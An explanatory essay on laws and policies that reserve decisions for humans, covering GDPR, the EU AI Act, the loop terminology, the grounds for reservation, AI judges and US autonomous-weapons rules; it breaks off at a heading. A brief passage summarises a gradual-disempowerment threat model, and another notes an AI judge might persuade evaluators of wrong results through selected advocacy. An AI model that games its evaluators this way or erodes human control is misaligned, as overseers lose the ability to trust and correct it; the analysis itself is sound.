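# Decisions Reserved for Humans in Law and Policy

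## What does it mean to reserve a decision for humans?

Governments, courts and armed forces use AI systems in work that officials, judges and soldiers once did unaided, such as sorting benefit claims, estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, or picking out targets. In response, some laws and policies require a person to make the decision. Canada requires this for federal decisions that seriously affect people, and a 2024 White House framework requires human involvement in the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other rules and proposals concern killing in war, court judgments, bail and sentencing, and official acts that involve discretion, meaning the freedom to choose between lawful outcomes after weighing the individual case. Lawmaking and voting are also reserved for humans, though mostly because constitutions were written for human legislators and voters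 and don't address whether AI could take those roles.

A reserved decision is one that a rule requires a human to make, whatever the people affected would prefer. A tenant who would rather have a machine's answer today than an official's in three months cannot choose the machine. A fully automated decision, by contrast, takes effect without a human considering the individual case.

The idea of reserving decisions for humans is much older than the systems that now make it pressing. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should not hand every task to computers. *The Limits of Computation*, a journal article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes the central passage, in which he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may get some of them right, but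 holds that "they ought not be given such tasks". In the longer extract that *Judging Computation* reprints, Weizenbaum calls the relevant issues ethical, not technological or mathematical.

A reservation differs from a ban because it covers something that people may do and machines may not. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* and pointed out that computers shouldn't do a task that nobody should do. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) agreed, but said they disagreed about psychotherapy. Both men thought people should sometimes practise it, but only Weizenbaum objected to a machine doing so, even one that "cured" its patients.

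Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of the argument in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. They describe a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions that are legitimate only if a human takes part in making each one. Supervising remotely or checking the results later is not enough. They name Weizenbaum as a predecessor but take his case to rest on computers' lack of compassion and wisdom, while theirs rests on who answers for the decision. The two arguments may be closer than Engin and colleagues suggest, since Weizenbaum had already granted that the machine could be right.

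### Review, oversight and disclosure

Many rules on AI involve a person without reserving any decision for humans. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on AI regulation, lists two such rules and one that does reserve tasks for humans. Under the first two, people should be told when they are dealing with an AI system and should be able to demand that a person review its decision. Under the third, states should reserve for humans the tasks that would risk violating human dignity if machines did them.

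A person who has a right to human review can leave it unused or give it up. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises it. Because of these exceptions, *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) rejects the common description of the article as a general prohibition and treats it as a set of conditions for automation. The consent exception alone means that Article 22 does not reserve these decisions for humans.

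A duty of human oversight concerns the system as a whole. The EU's AI Act imposes one on "high-risk" systems (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of July 2026). Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. A housing office could meet all these requirements and still let software settle thousands of claims while one trained employee watches the dashboard. The article contains one rule that works much like a reservation. Where a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. The high-risk duties are not yet in effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into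 Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that they now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

A duty to disclose is the least demanding requirement. A letter stating that an automated system refused a claim would satisfy that duty, but if the law reserved the decision for humans, the same letter would be proof of a violation.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and court or agency documents from around the world and finds that few fully reserve decisions for humans. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize human discretion, and ten of those concern American risk-assessment tools, usually stating that staff may depart from the score. Seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Canada's directive, one of the fourteen, explicitly states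 that for decisions with high or very high impact, "the final decision must be made by a human".

### The loop

Engineers and officials describe a person's place in an automated process in relation to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a result and acts on it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the term back to at least a 1965 NASA review and quotes definitions that Human Rights Watch wrote for weapons in 2012. Those definitions also apply fairly easily to ordinary life.

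With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the individual action, as when a banking app holds a payment until the customer presses "confirm". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as a driver does with adaptive cruise control. With the human out of the loop, the system acts with nobody watching, as when a spam filter deletes a message that the recipient never sees.

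DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the military should drop the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", because which one applies depends on the process being described. In his cruise-control example, a driver who steers and switches the system on and off is in the loop if the process is driving the car. The same driver at the same moment is on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The terms also set no minimum standard, so a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on counts as "in the loop" just as much as one who studies the evidence. DiNapoli would replace them with "meaningful human control", a standard much used in weapons debates, which requires that a human understand a use of force and be able to direct or stop it.

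Decision support is software that informs, ranks, scores or recommends while a human formally decides, like a satnav that offers three routes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, as when the driver ignores the satnav and takes a road she knows. The AI Act mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of it. That is a modest demand, because much research, some of it in Green's survey, finds that experts are prone to this bias.

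"Human in the loop" describes how people have set up a process, while a reservation is a legal requirement that the process must meet. A bank may put a human in the loop for its own reasons, even if no rule requires it.

### One refusal, five ways

Suppose a city housing office refuses a tenant's claim for housing benefit. The office could organise the refusal in any of these ways:

1. A caseworker reads the tenant's file and refuses the claim.
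2. Software gathers income records and flags a mismatch. The caseworker reads the file and refuses.
3. Software recommends refusal, and no letter goes out until the caseworker clicks "approve".
4. Software refuses, and the letter leaves after two days unless a caseworker monitoring the queue stops it.
5. Software refuses and sends the letter. No official looks at the case unless the tenant complains.

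If Canada's directive governed this office and the system fell in one of the two highest impact levels, the directive would draw the line between stages 3 and 4. It would also require specific points of human involvement before the final decision, so a single click at the end might not be enough.

It is harder to tell where the GDPR draws the line. Article 22 clearly covers stage 5, and presumably stage 4 in any case that nobody opened. Whether it covers stage 3 depends on what the caseworker does before clicking. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes automated processing as processing "without human intervention", and read literally, one click is an intervention. Green cites stricter guidance from European data protection authorities, which wanted more than "a token gesture", and from the UK regulator,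 which held that the article still applies to a rubber-stamped decision.

A decision that Article 22 covers may still be lawful. For example, a national statute can authorise stage 5 for housing benefit. The article guarantees a right to human intervention when the automated decision is based on consent or contract. When the decision is based on a statute, the article requires only that the statute contain "suitable measures" to protect the person, so whether the tenant can insist on seeing an official depends on what the legislature wrote.

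Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", so the thoughtless click at stage 3 now falls into the same category as stage 5. But the Act also made it easier to use solely automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

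The AI Act's oversight duty will permit stage 4. The duty will apply to a system like this one because, as *AllotNet* (2026) notes, the Act classes software that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. *AllotNet* presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, and its developers follow their own rule, which depends on the outcome: the system may build a queue for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". In the housing office, that rule would forbid refusals at stages 4 and 5.

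James Baker argues in *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020), which DiNapoli cites, that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy it. This view would remove all these distinctions, since even stage 5 would have a human decision-maker and no machine could ever breach a reservation. Engin and colleagues respond to a similar claim. They are concerned with decisions that nobody can specify fully in advance, and they argue that when software applies a principle to a case its authors did not foresee, writing the rules does not amount to making the decision. Their answer is convincing when a refusal depends on whether the tenant had good reason to leave a previous home. It is much weaker when the refusal depends on an income limit, because the legislature settled the matter when it chose the number.

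### Where a reservation can be written down

How much a reservation is worth depends on the document that contains it, and especially on who can change that document.

Of the laws that might reserve a decision for humans, constitutions are the hardest to change and the vaguest about machines. Article 92 of Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to judges, and the US Constitution begins its age and citizenship requirements for the House of Representatives with the words "No Person". Neither text would exclude machines unless a court held that "judges" and "Person" mean human beings. Courts would probably read them that way, and an ordinary law could not undo that reading.

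Statutes bind everyone within their scope, and courts enforce them until a legislature amends or repeals them. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative act only where another law permits it and the authority has no discretion. Statutes can change quickly. According to the British government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025 plans for commencement*, most of the Act's data protection changes take effect on 5 February 2026, less than eight years after the GDPR first applied in Britain.

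Courts make narrower rules for themselves. A 2025 policy of the High Court in Kerala, India, forbids the district judges it supervises from using AI to reach findings or judgments. Case law can also reserve decisions for judges. Green describes two examples, *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) and *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). In both, state supreme courts allowed sentencing judges to consult risk scores, which are statistical estimates of how likely a person is to reoffend, as long as the judges kept their discretion over the sentence.

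A directive binds the officials or soldiers under the body that issues it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that Canada's directive binds federal institutions but not provinces or companies. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it without congressional approval. The 2024 White House framework prohibits agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from critical nuclear steps, but a president can withdraw it.

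A treaty reserving the decision to kill for humans would bind the states that ratified it, but governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014 without adopting one. Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross said in 2018 that "decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans", and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement created a legal duty, though a government that broke its own commitment would face some diplomatic consequences.

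Company usage policies work through contract. OpenAI's October 2025 policies bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, employment and migration without human review. The company can cut off customers who break the terms, and it can change the terms. A tenant rejected by a customer's software is not a party to the contract.

| Domain | Instrument | What it requires of a human | Does it bind? |
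|---|---|---|---|
| Killing in war | US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | "Appropriate" judgment over the use of force, with no general duty to approve each strike | Yes, within the US military |
| Nuclear launch | White House framework (2024) | A human "in the loop" for critical steps | Yes, for US executive agencies, while it stands |
| Nuclear launch | Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Control over the decision to use the weapons | No |
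| Court judgments | German Basic Law, Article 92 | Judicial power rests with judges | Yes, though it does not mention machines |
| Court judgments | Kerala High Court policy (2025) | Judges reach findings and judgments without AI | Yes, for the district courts under it |
| Bail and sentencing | *Malenchik* and *Loomis* (sentencing only) | The judge weighs the risk score and keeps discretion | Yes, in Indiana and Wisconsin courts |
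| Acts of public authorities | Canada's directive | The final decision, at the two highest impact levels | Yes, for federal institutions |
| Acts of public authorities | German Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | Any administrative act that involves discretion | Yes, for authorities under that Act |
| Lawmaking | US Constitution, rules on eligibility | Only a "Person" may sit in the House | Yes, though it does not mention machines |

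## On what grounds is a decision kept for humans?

Weizenbaum thought that a computer should not judge a case even if it could judge it correctly. Many people who want a human to decide have a simpler worry, that the computer will get the case wrong. The difference matters more as AI systems improve, because a performance-based reason like theirs no longer applies if machines come to decide better than people do, while a performance-independent reason like Weizenbaum's would still hold.

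Six arguments recur in the debate:

1. Irreversible error: nobody can repair the harm that some wrong decisions do. Machines make these errors more often than people, so people should make the decisions.
2. Individual judgment: some cases have features that no rule and no past data anticipated. Only a person can recognise them and decide accordingly.
3. Accountability: whoever uses power over someone must answer for it. Software can't lose a job, stand trial or feel shame, so it can't answer.
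4. Democratic authorship: a community may coerce its members only through decisions that members make. Software isn't a member.
5. Dignity: a person facing judgment deserves a judge who knows what it is to weigh reasons and live with the result. Software doesn't know this.
6. Leverage: institutions serve people partly because they need people to run them. Each decision that passes to software reduces the need.

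The arguments from irreversible error and individual judgment depend on machines doing something badly. The arguments from accountability, authorship, dignity and leverage apply however well machines perform. Leverage becomes more pressing as machines improve, because better machines make it easier to do without people.

How far each argument applies depends on the case, and differs considerably between a £70 parking fine, an asylum claim from someone who fears torture at home and a five-year prison sentence.

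### Errors and unusual cases

Some wrong decisions cause harm that cannot be reversed. A council can refund a driver it wrongly fined, but a government that wrongly refuses asylum may send someone back to be tortured, and an appeal court that frees a prisoner after three years cannot return those years.

Permanent mistakes are a reason to keep a decision for humans only if there is evidence that a machine would make more of them, because a human judge's mistakes are just as permanent. Human judges have a poor record in asylum law. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024), John Tasioulas cites an American study in which one judge admitted 5% of asylum applicants and another admitted 88%. Applications went to judges at random, so the two can't both have been applying the law well.

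The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls unwanted variation in decisions "noise", and points out that an algorithm gives an asylum seeker the same answer on a Monday as on a Wednesday. Tasioulas objects that departing from a rule isn't necessarily noise, because there is sometimes a good reason to do it, and what matters is whether the judge can reliably recognise one.

Individual judgment can matter even for a parking fine, if the driver stopped on a yellow line because her passenger was having a heart attack. Such cases are rare enough that a right to appeal to an official would deal with most of them. But nearly every asylum claim depends on a particular person's story, and sentencing usually involves the offender's history and prospects as well as the crime, so the argument from individual judgment is strong in both. The argument still depends on humans judging better than software. If software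 learned to spot the heart attack more reliably than a tired clerk, the same argument would favour the software.

### Who answers for the decision

Engin and colleagues base their case for a "Non-Delegable Core" on accountability. The weak point is the inference that if software can't answer for a decision, nobody does. Ministers and agency heads already take responsibility for thousands of decisions they never see, and a council can answer for a fine its software issued. An asylum agency could also take general responsibility for its system, but that may not satisfy a refused applicant, who wants somebody to answer for the refusal of her claim.

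Human judges are also less accountable than the argument implies. In the United States, people normally cannot sue a judge for damages over a judicial act, however bad the sentence. Judges do give public reasons that a higher court can examine. If accountability means giving such reasons, software that wrote good ones might satisfy it. Anyone who still objects must explain why reasons from software aren't good enough, and at that point the argument from accountability starts to depend on the argument from dignity.

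### The rule of law and the person judged

Tasioulas gives the most careful version of the dignity argument. He considers software that replaces appeal judges rather than advising them, and he deliberately picks a standard on which it should do well, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller's modest account of the rule of law. Fuller held that laws should be general, public, forward-looking, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and that officials should follow them. Machines don't get tired, take bribes or favour particular defendants, so they ought to be good at the last requirement, which Fuller called congruence.

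Tasioulas thinks congruence depends on how a judge reaches a decision as well as on whether the law required that decision, though most people consider only the second. In his view, the main purpose of the rule of law is to respect people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from their impulses, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the conclusion. Clear and stable laws let people take the law into account in this reasoning, and officials who ignore the law frustrate plans that people based on it. He holds that the AI tools he has in mind lack rational autonomy because they pursue whatever goal someone gives them, and he asks whether a decision-maker without it can fully respect it in others.

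Tasioulas opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One hurries between enslaved patients, prescribing treatment without explaining or listening. The other treats free citizens, learns from them, and prescribes nothing until they agree. Plato's speakers prefer the second doctor, and their preference doesn't obviously depend on which one cures more patients. Tasioulas thinks a good legal process adds similar values: explainability, answerability, and reciprocity between the judge and the person judged.

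Tasioulas doesn't think these values settle the matter, and he mentions backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. For a litigant who may wait many years for a human judge, a correct machine decision next week could well be worth some loss of reciprocity. The case for a machine decision is even clearer for a parking fine, since few drivers care about reciprocity with the person who issued it. For a prison sentence, the loss is much greater.

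### Role-reversible judgment

The best-known version of the argument from democratic authorship is in Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They hold that a judge should be someone who could stand in the defendant's place, and they write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a neighbour of assault lives under the same law and could one day face the same charge, so she judges with the thought "there but for the grace of God go I". They think this makes judgment a form of self-rule, because those who judge may also be judged. They don't claim that juries arose for this reason, but they think it explains some core features of the jury and is among the best reasons to keep it.

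Parking fines meet the condition of role-reversibility, since parking adjudicators can be fined too, yet hardly anyone would insist on a human decision there. Role-reversibility therefore can't determine which decisions to reserve for humans unless something else, presumably the severity of the outcome, decides where it matters. Asylum is a harder problem. A judge who is a citizen will never have to ask her own country for asylum, so although she can imagine being a refugee, she isn't exposed to her own rulings as a juror is. So the argument gives its strongest support in criminal sentencing and rather little in asylum, although a wrong asylum decision can be fatal.

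Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects more generally that role-reversibility is valuable for what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things by other means. For example, a judge who could be subject to her own rulings has a reason to be careful, but strict testing might make software careful too. Role-reversibility would then be a requirement for human judges only.

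Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. They say their argument would hold even if AI judges were better than human judges in every utilitarian sense.

Tasioulas gives a reason to doubt the claim about mercy, though he is sceptical of AI judges himself. He notes that the law can contain mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat an offender's repentance as a ground for a lighter sentence. Software could apply that guideline if it could tell real repentance from feigned repentance, which human judges also find difficult. The claim therefore has to be narrowed to say that mercy means something only when it comes from a person who might need it herself. That is plausible for prison sentences, but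 many defendants would presumably give up that meaning for a shorter sentence.

### Volokh's robot judge

Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that an AI judge should be assessed by the quality of its output rather than on any of the grounds above. He proposes a blind contest, named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. In one version, a program and ten average performers would each complete ten tasks, and ten experts would grade the results without knowing which were the program's. If the program did at least as well as the average performer, it would be an adequate substitute. It wouldn't have to be perfect, because the people it replaced weren't perfect either.

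Volokh would judge a program's rulings on the law by whether its written opinions persuade experts that the result is right, and its findings of fact by using cases where the truth is known. Once a program had consistently written drafts that human judges adopted almost without change, courts could promote it from assistant to judge, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. Volokh would require the program to give more written reasons than human judges usually do, since nobody can trust its character.

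Volokh imagines two AI judges, Judge Hal, who follows legal rules, and Judge Robby, who generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If Robby's opinions persuaded a panel more often than Hal's, Volokh would choose Robby. He values a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility only because they help produce fair and sound results.

This is a powerful reply to the arguments from error and individual judgment, which are themselves about results. Human judges have prejudices, and it would be odd to keep them for the quality of their decisions after they had lost a fair contest on quality. But persuasiveness is a risky measure. Volokh's program would construct persuasive arguments for each possible outcome and then select the most persuasive, so it might convince the experts of a wrong result through skill in advocacy. He accepts that evaluators have biases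 and can fall for fallacies, and rightly observes that this is equally true when people choose human judges. But no human candidate can draft a million opinions and submit the one most likely to persuade the panel. A sounder contest would show the experts the best opinion for each side.

Volokh's test measures only results, so he has much less to say to someone who cares about process. His disagreement with Tasioulas comes down to whether a prisoner who received the correct sentence from a machine would still have a legitimate complaint. Volokh's position implies that she would not, while Tasioulas's implies that she would, though other considerations might outweigh it. No measurement of how well AI systems judge cases could show which of them is right. Tasioulas's view is more convincing for sentencing, where the state condemns someone as well as calculating a term. Volokh's is more convincing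 for parking fines, and he expects the public to accept AI arbitration between consenting businesses long before it accepts AI judges for criminal defendants.

### Institutions that need people

The argument from leverage is less about the person judged than about everyone else. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and any of them can refuse, strike or leak. If AI systems did the work instead, governments and companies would have less reason to keep people content, and people's loss of influence in one area could speed up its loss in others. For instance, a company that no longer needed workers could still spend money to shape the law.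 This could happen without any AI system rebelling, and each replacement could be sensible in itself.

On this argument, the choice of which domains to reserve should depend less on the stakes of an individual case than on whether the people who do the work could stop a government from abusing its power by refusing to do it. Soldiers, police officers, judges, jurors, tax collectors and election staff could all do that. Prison sentences qualify easily, because a government that wants to jail its opponents needs somebody to convict them. Asylum qualifies to some extent, since officials can refuse to carry out unlawful removals, but parking fines don't qualify at all.

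The number of people involved also matters. A rule that one human must sign each order would preserve very little leverage if a single loyal official could sign ten thousand a day. Tasioulas worries that people who no longer decide real cases would lose the skill to check the software that does.

The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. Some regimes have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, but human officials have also carried out many atrocities. Much of people's leverage also comes from their wages and taxes, and reserving a few public decisions for humans would not protect that. Kulveit and his co-authors seem to accept this, because their possible remedies include taxes on AI revenue as well as human oversight of critical decisions.

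### How legislatures and courts actually choose

In practice, nobody has used these arguments to draw up a list of domains. Courts and legislatures stayed human because the people who wrote constitutions knew of no alternative. Volokh reads Article III of the US Constitution, which governs the federal courts, as requiring human judges, partly because it gives them salaries and another article requires them to take an oath. He thinks AI judges would need a constitutional amendment with broad support. His reading covers a routine contract dispute in federal court as well as a murder trial. But it doesn't clearly cover an asylum hearing, since American immigration judges work for the Justice Department and aren't Article III judges.

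Other reservations followed scandals. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused about 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The next year California passed a law that forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that judgment. The argument from irreversible error fits this law well, because a patient who doesn't get treatment in time may not recover. But doctors signed Cigna's refusals, so requiring a doctor's decision doesn't by itself prevent what ProPublica described.

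Professional lobbying also shapes which decisions are reserved for humans. The California Medical Association sponsored the insurance law, which reserves a decision for its members. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies and individuals from using AI to provide therapy, with the support of the state's social workers' association. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative and supporting tasks. The Illinois law is a reservation in the full sense, because clients can't choose an AI therapist even if they prefer one. Illinois has in effect taken Weizenbaum's side in his 1976 argument with McCarthy over this question.

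California's 2026 ban on firing workers by AI alone came after a union campaign. The California Labor Federation had sponsored an earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025 because he thought its notice requirements would cover too many ordinary business tools. The ban gives workers limited protection, since it requires only that a human make the decision, and a Californian employer can generally dismiss someone without giving a good reason.

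None of this makes these laws mistaken, and doctors and therapists probably know more than most people about how a machine could fail their patients. But asylum seekers have no professional association with similar influence, so decisions that mainly affect people like them are less likely to be reserved for humans.

Public intuition is the other influence. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. The sample matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person rated 12 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral, so only about 70 people rated each use. Participants also marked which of five qualities applied to each use they rated, including being risky and reducing accountability.

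| Use of AI | Average rating (1–7) | Share calling it risky | Share saying it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about launching nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 64% |
| Criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 72% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 67% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 68% |
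| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% |
| Traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 52% |

The order is what one would expect from most of the six arguments, with sentencing at one end of the three test cases and minor fines at the other. Small differences between rows don't mean much, though, because the wording varied. The items on sentencing and hiring specified that no human would review the decision, while the one on asylum mentioned only "relying on AI".

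Perceived risk falls fairly steadily down the table, while concern about accountability stays between 52% and 72%. This suggests that worries about performance explain much of the difference between domains, and that the public might object less if AI systems became visibly safer. People with more experience of AI rated its uses as somewhat more acceptable, though experience may not be the cause.

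Ratings depend on more than risk. Across the 100 uses, risk and benefit alone accounted for about 70% of the variation in average ratings, and adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability raised this to 91%. Part of that fit may come from people ticking bad qualities for uses they already disliked. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this, the five qualities explained 47% of the variation.

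The ratings are a poor basis for a list of reserved decisions, because people reject many uses of AI that involve no public decision. Respondents found a romantic relationship with an AI robot (1.89) about as unacceptable as AI sentencing. They also distinguished between uses that seem alike, giving 3.14 to an AI psychologist as someone's main mental health support but 4.25 to AI emotional support in a personal crisis. The Illinois law similarly restricts therapy but exempts peer support and self-help materials.

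## Must a human decide to use lethal force?

No treaty in force requires a human to make each decision to kill in war. International humanitarian law, the rules that govern how armies fight, has no dedicated rule on autonomous weapons, but it applies to them as it does to rifles and artillery. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. That person may not know which target it will strike, when, or where, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. A drone whose pilot picks the target and fires by remote control isn't an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

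### The duties of an attacker

The law requires an attacker to observe distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. It also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A uniform or a rifle therefore isn't enough to identify a lawful target, since a farmer may carry a rifle and a soldier who has just surrendered may still have one at his feet.

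Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. An officer who could destroy an ammunition truck parked beside a bakery has to weigh the likely harm to the people in the queue against the military value of destroying the truck that day. The answer may change if the truck is about to supply an assault or if the bakery closes at noon.

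Precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, warn them if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

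These duties fall on people, because a weapon can't have duties. But an officer may be able to meet all three without approving every strike, if she knows enough when she launches an autonomous weapon about what it will do. She can judge in advance who might be harmed if the weapon will attack enemy radars on an empty stretch of coast for twenty minutes. She can't if it will spend two days finding and attacking armed men in a city, because many of the facts she would have to weigh don't exist yet at launch. She also can't call off an attack she doesn't know is happening.

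On this reading, existing law already prohibits some uses of autonomous weapons and allows others, depending mostly on how long the weapon operates, over what area and against what targets. Governments disagree about whether they also need new binding rules.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department wrote its own rule in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment".

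U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often read it that way, because a weapon can be designed to allow for human judgment without an operator having to approve each target. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, noted that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained. The clearest evidence that the directive doesn't prohibit weapons that select and attack targets by themselves is that it contains a procedure for approving them. *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a guide from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, confirms that the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a human in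 the loop.

Senior officials must approve the weapon twice. Before formal development begins, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman. A later version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved. Developers must also test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.

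One provision does cover individual attacks. A weapon must complete them within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Within those limits, nobody has to approve each attack. People exercise judgment when senior officials approve the type of weapon, when a commander decides to use it, and when an operator switches it on or off. In the earlier housing office example, this would be closer to software sending refusals while a caseworker watches the queue than to a caseworker clicking "approve".

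The main exemption from the senior approvals for autonomous weapons covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. This exemption is hard to object to, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and the ship could be sunk if an officer had to confirm each shot.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is more worrying. These attack only targets that an operator has selected, but software may have suggested those targets. AI-generated target lists, such as those of Israel's Lavender system in Gaza, wouldn't trigger the review as long as a person picked from them. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

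The directive also doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons. It binds only the Defense Department, so, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out, it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised its rules on foreign sales, because the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once another country has it.

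### The revision of the directive

The 2023 text was still current in June 2026, when President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and requires a review every year after that. It doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. It calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, the role of a human on the loop.

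The 90 days ended in early September, but officials were still working on the revision late that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of Washington Post reporting. The June memorandum also immediately rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework that kept a human in the loop for nuclear launch.

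The department's targeting doctrine, its manual for choosing what to attack, has moved further than the directive. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carries Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop, and describes a future shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

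A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. If that is accurate, current practice is stricter than the directive requires. But the department could abandon that practice without changing the directive, and outsiders might not find out.

There is also some evidence that the Pentagon doesn't always follow its own guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system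 after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the office in charge of teaching these guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

### The Red Cross proposal

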